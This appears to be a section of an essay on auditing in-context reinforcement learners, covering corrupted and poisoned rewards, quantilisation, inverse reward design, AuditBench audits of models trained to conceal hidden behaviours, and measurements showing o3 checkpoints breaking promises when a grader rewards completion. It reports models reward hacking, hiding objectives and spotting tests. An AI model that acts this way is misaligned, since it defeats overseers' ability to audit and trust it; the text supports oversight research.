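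When no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent less ambitious. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If few states are corrupt and many are good, it will probably pick a good one. Under the paper's assumptions, the average loss is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, that comes to about 0.06.

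One experiment tested quantilisation in a 5 by 5 grid with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles, Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.765, though the results varied widely between runs. With a single goal tile, the same agent averaged only 0.049. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, and a deliberate attacker would try to prevent that.

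### A stated reward as evidence of intent

Designers can supply a different kind of evidence if they know which situations they had in mind when they chose a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted based on the environment it was written for.

In their example, a robot must reach a target over dirt and grass. Its designer, Alice, rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, because her test environment contains none. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

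The method assumes that Alice is reasonably good at choosing rewards for the environment she knows:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the stated reward in that environment).

The larger β is, the more competent the robot assumes Alice to be. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute probabilities for the true reward. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 per cell. In a world without lava, all three values lead to the same behaviour, so Alice's reward is not evidence for any of them, even if she wrote 0 for lava. The robot learns a good deal about grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

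The robot then plans cautiously. It draws several possible true rewards from its probabilities and chooses the route with the best worst case. A short cut across one lava cell could reduce its reward by 10, so a detour of a few steps is better. In simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings that lava changed. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots had more difficulty inferring what Alice's reward implied, because they had to work from the sorted terrain instead of the raw readings.

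This approach suits misspecified rewards better than poisoned ones because it assumes that whoever supplied the reward was trying to convey what they wanted, and an attacker tries to do the opposite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of the designer's mistakes leaves out systematic bias, and that the true reward has to be close to one the robot considers possible. A task prior places this second limit on an in-context learner too.

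Caution has a drawback here too, because the robot avoids everything unfamiliar and would go around an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it goes around lava. An equally cautious agent that reads its rewards after deployment would distrust any reward that arrives in a situation its operators had not anticipated, and those are often the situations where the operators most need to correct it.

Asking people for more information can reduce this drawback. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to compare possible reward functions, choosing the comparisons that would reveal most about the true one. This did substantially better in new environments than inferring the true reward from a single stated reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments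 and treats these as evidence of one true reward. A requirement that isn't apparent in one environment may then show up in another, much as observing a state from a second vantage point can expose it as corrupt.

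## What an audit of the weights can and cannot show

Faulty sensors, attackers and well-meaning operators all influence an in-context learner through its observed rewards. A weight-level audit takes place before any of those rewards exist. The argument that it must therefore miss something runs like this:

1. Frozen weights fix a mapping from contexts to actions.
2. In an agent that learns in context, that mapping leads to different pursued goals for different reward histories.
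3. The rewards that arrive after deployment are not in the weights.
4. So the weights alone do not settle which goal the agent will pursue.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that goals vary with reward histories, which is an empirical claim about particular agents. The premise holds for the agents that learned to search the Dark Room, but it mostly failed for the language models that Kwon and colleagues tested. Those models depended far more on the earlier attempts in their context than on the scores, so for them the argument would have to be about attempts instead of rewards.

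Even if the weights don't determine an agent's goal, they could narrow it down to two or three candidates, so a weight-level audit could still be informative.

### How much the rewards add in one room

The weights can leave much of what an agent will do undetermined. In Dark Key-to-Door, where the key and door are invisible, a single set of weights has to serve 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks.

If every task is equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 6,561, or about 12.7, bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. All of this information has to come from the context, half from the position of the key and half from the position of the door. Auditors who understood the weights perfectly but had no record of the context could only guess the task, with one chance in 6,561 of being right.

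The 12.7 bits needed to specify the agent's destination are missing from the weights, but they are very little information compared with what the weights contain. The weights have to encode how to search a room, that the key comes before the door, and how to get back to a remembered place, and auditors could in principle learn all of that. The missing bits matter little if every cell in the room is harmless, but if one cell holds something fragile, auditors would very much want to know whether the agent is going there.

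### Could auditors cover every context?

One objection is that the weights determine how the agent maps contexts to actions. Auditors with a copy of the network can give it any record and watch what it does. A complete audit would cover every record the agent could receive, including those that deployment produces.

This is right in principle and partly practical for Dark Key-to-Door. Auditors could write 6,561 records, one for each placement of the key and the door, and note where the agent goes after each. But these records contain only correct rewards. If a sensor or an attacker can produce a false reward in any cell, any set of cells could appear in the record as rewarded, and there are 2⁸¹ such sets, more than 10²⁴. Varying the order of the visits multiplies the number of possible records further.

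Auditors could avoid trying every record if they understood the network's procedure. For the small networks whose weights exactly perform temporal difference learning, anyone can calculate the value estimates for an untried record. No comparable description exists for a large language model. Even with a perfect description, auditors would still need the record of a particular agent in use to work out its goal, because the description would only specify where an agent goes given its record.

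Auditors could sometimes predict the rewards an agent will receive after deployment. Suppose a company writes its own reward program, freezes it together with the network, and knows the environment well. Those rewards are still not in the weights, but auditors could work them out by simulating the program, network and environment together. This would work for a closed world such as a computer game. It would work less well if the rewards came from customers or from sensors that wear out, and an attacker would try to make the simulation fail.

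### One constant goal

On the constant-goal interpretation, discussed earlier with the Dark Room, the agent's goal is always reward, and it uses its record only to learn how to get it. If this is correct, auditors could discover that goal before deployment.

People disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that aim at reward. A question on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, contrasts two positions. One is that reward becomes an agent's target only under narrow conditions, which will not apply to increasingly powerful systems. The writer gwern defends the other position, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

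Training can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it, which is a reason for doubt. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there.

ICRL training removes many such alternatives. The rewarded cell changes from task to task, so a fixed preference for column 2 does not help. Returning to places where the input contained a 1 helps in every task. The constant-goal interpretation is therefore more plausible for these agents than for one trained on a single task.

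Whether an agent aims at reward also depends on the training method. RL² adjusts the weights to increase reward, so a standing tendency to pursue reward is a natural result. Algorithm Distillation only trains a transformer to copy a program that learns from reward. If that program had a flaw, such as exploring for too long, a faithful copy would keep it even where it reduced the reward, while an agent that aimed at reward would try to correct it.

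"Reward" could also mean several things here. Redwood Research describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, but an AI might instead want reinforcement for each action. The bandit network gave up some immediate reward when it used its first choice to read a clue from the eleventh arm, which counts against the idea that this network wanted reinforcement for each action.

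The best evidence of a standing tendency in language models comes from experiments with invented documents about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of honesty to the tests of coding style. A model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot complete its task without it. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint of o3. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task.

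| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Suppose auditors had examined the late checkpoint and correctly reported that it tends to do what it believes its grader rewards. The company would have learned something very useful, that anyone who controls the grader has a good deal of control over the model. But it still would not know whether the model keeps its promises, because the model kept them 91% of the time with one belief about what the grader rewards and 13% with the other.

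Two results give good reason to trust the method. The researchers trained three models, each to please a different authority (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and the measurement identified the right one for each model on short Python tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference was also 86 percentage points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The honesty results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

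Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can depend on the kind of input a model receives. A model may think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but follow simpler habits in ordinary conversation. If so, even the supposedly constant goal varies with context.

If the constant-goal interpretation is right, auditors could learn the most important fact about an agent from its weights, which is that it will go wherever it can expect the most reward based on its record. They would still need to know the rewards in that record to predict where it will go.

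### What the task prior rules out

The task prior also limits the goals that rewards can induce, so auditors who could read it would have a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Suppose training had made one placement of the key and the door 90% likely and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other 6,560. If each task came up as often after deployment as in training, auditors who guessed the most likely placement would be right 90% of the time. The context would have to supply only about 1.7 bits on average to identify the task, compared with 12.7 if all placements were equally likely.

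That average hides the cases auditors probably care about most. One time in ten, the task would be one of the 6,560 others, and the auditors would have almost no idea which. An attacker could make this happen much more often.

A complete list of possible goals is also difficult to obtain, because the training tasks may not include them all. Laskin and colleagues' agent met fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks in training, yet performed almost optimally in tests on mostly unfamiliar ones. A list of its training tasks would have left out more than two thirds of the possible goals, many of which the agent could apparently adopt.

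An audit of the weights is more informative when the agent's prior is narrow, because definite predictions are hardest to make about an agent that can learn almost anything from its rewards.

### What current audits look for

Published audits of language models have mostly looked for a disposition that the model acquired in training and conceals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective of hacking its rewards. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective, and three found it.

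*AuditBench* used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or building exploitable flaws into reward functions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess to it, also in two ways, so there were 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

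The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
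| Forcing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another model generated many varied prompts, and the investigator never looked inside the network. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

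Auditors can also find relevant activity inside a network without understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were a strong hint, but the investigator usually still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Auditors could similarly find the parts of an in-context learner that respond to reward and struggle to work out which goals those parts would lead to.

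Some of the 14 behaviours appear only in certain contexts. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no tool for examining activations helped. When it had the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with another, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic and so revealed what its training had contained. A similar technique might reveal part of a task prior, but it couldn't reveal rewards that nobody had given yet.

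None of the 14 behaviours is a response to a record of rewards, and none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe shows a model the same attempts with different scores. The investigator could have typed such a record into the chat but had no particular reason to. Kwon and colleagues and Sasnauskas and colleagues did change the rewards in the context, but to study learning and robustness, not to look for hidden goals. A model could do well in an audit like *AuditBench* and still adopt a harmful goal after a few misleading rewards.

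There are other reasons to treat the success rates with caution. The hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave traces that are easy to find. Each model also had one correct answer to find, whereas the correct answer for an in-context learner changes with the record of rewards it has seen. In a benchmark for such agents, auditors could predict where an agent will go, given rewards they have not tried. This would measure how well they understand the way the agent's behaviour depends on rewards, which a good audit could reveal.

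### Testing the response to rewards

To make predictions of that kind, auditors would need to change only the rewards and see what the agent does. Researchers have tried this in small settings, including bandits, mazes and a language model's programs. Run and Ding propose the reward switch as a standard test.

The result would be measured mainly by return, but an audit of goals would also have to record what the agent brings about. If the goal moves from A to B and the agent then earns nothing, it may be waiting at A, wandering around, or heading somewhere else. These would be three different findings, but the return would be the same for each.

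**Evidence needed to switch.** In the earlier example with two places, each zero at A divides the odds for A by 4. If an agent that picks the likelier place leaves A after two zeros but not after one, its prior odds for A must have been between 4 and 16 to 1. Auditors could thus learn something about the prior without inspecting the network, but only if they knew how far the agent trusts its rewards. If the agent expects 40% of rewards to be coin flips, each zero divides the odds by only about 2.1, and an agent with prior odds of 3 to 1 would also leave after two zeros.

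If the agents use posterior sampling, the probability that they go to B distinguishes them:

| Zeros seen at A | Trusting agent, prior odds 9 to 1 | Cautious agent, prior odds 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 31% | 41% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |

The trusting agent starts out more committed to A and moves away from it faster. Auditors who saw only when the agent switched would miss this difference, which would matter later, for example if the operators needed to correct a stronger habit. Nobody seems to have used this calculation in an audit. The closest proposals are Run and Ding's recovery tests, which also vary how much pre-change history the record contains.

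To test whether rewards can induce each goal that worries them, auditors could give the agent a record in which that goal has already earned rewards. Letting the agent explore would be a weaker test because it might never come across the goal. If 300 randomly chosen records of some kind all fail to induce the goal, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of records of that kind would induce it. This result doesn't protect against someone who deliberately searches for the records that would.

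The auditors could search for an attack themselves by training an attacker, as Sasnauskas and colleagues did, but training it to send the agent to a forbidden cell. This remains a proposal for in-context learners. If the attacker failed, that would be better evidence than 300 failed random attempts, though a stronger attacker might still succeed.

**Persistence.** Auditors also need to know how long an agent keeps pursuing a goal after the rewards have changed. Run and Ding suggest testing the agent in the same situation with four different contexts:

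- no record at all;
- valid evidence about the current rewards;
- the same valid evidence together with outdated evidence;
- a record from which somebody who knows when the rewards changed has removed everything earlier.

They define sensitivity to outdated context as

return with valid evidence − return with valid and outdated evidence.

If a Dark Room agent earns 15 with a record of the current goal and 9 when the record also contains rewards from an old goal, its sensitivity is the difference, 6. The outdated evidence should be strong, such as a series of highly successful episodes, because weak evidence is easy to ignore. The contexts should otherwise match in length and format. The auditors should then bring the old goal back, since an agent can score well on this measure just by forgetting everything quickly.

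Rentschler and Roberts tried a simple version of this protocol with maps that changed during a run, and their model coped well, but most of the protocol is still only a proposal. Run and Ding also suggest that auditors check whether the training data contains cases in which once-useful context becomes invalid, and whether training rewards the model for changing its behaviour when that happens. If not, the agent is unlikely to give up outdated goals promptly.

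Language models, unlike the Dark Room agent, can recognize a test, so Højmark and colleagues consider in-context experiments an unreliable measurement. Such experiments can sometimes work. A late o3 checkpoint, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues selected that example for its clarity, and they also show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and writing the code that the user would prefer. A model that declines a suspicious reward during an audit might still accept an ordinary-looking one.

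Fine-tuning the beliefs into the model avoids some of this suspicion, but the auditors are then studying an altered copy. It also bypasses the model's response to rewards in the context, which is what they want to measure. A more promising approach might be to edit only the rewards in records from real use, provided those records were kept.

### Keeping the rewards

Operators need a deployed agent's context as well as its weights to know what it is pursuing. At a minimum, they would have to record every reward the agent observed (with its time and source), the version of the weights, and each time they cleared the context.

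A list of rewards is not enough to reconstruct the agent's goal, because the network may have received only some of them. A program may have dropped the oldest, retrieved a few from storage or replaced a hundred with a summary. Operators should keep the exact input at each important decision. For a recurrent network such as RL², they should also keep the hidden state, since the current input contains only the latest reward.

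With such a record, investigators could change one reward, rerun a decision and see whether the agent would have acted differently. For example, if an agent had started throwing parcels, they could find out whether it would have stopped without the high rewards from its first few throws. They could also test a correction on a copy of the agent before applying it to the one in use.

Run and Ding's checklist for experiments is the closest thing to a standard for these records. Researchers who follow it report what their system writes to memory, retrieves, compresses, forgets and resets, and how much context the agent has. Run and Ding wrote it to make research papers comparable, so applying it to deployed products would extend it beyond its original purpose.

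Even a complete record contains only the observed rewards, so operators could have people independently judge a sample of the same behaviour and store their judgements next to the rewards. They could also compare incoming rewards with the range the auditors tested. If the audit covered rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the agent receives a 3, nobody has checked what it will do next, so the operators would have good reason to pause it and test a copy.
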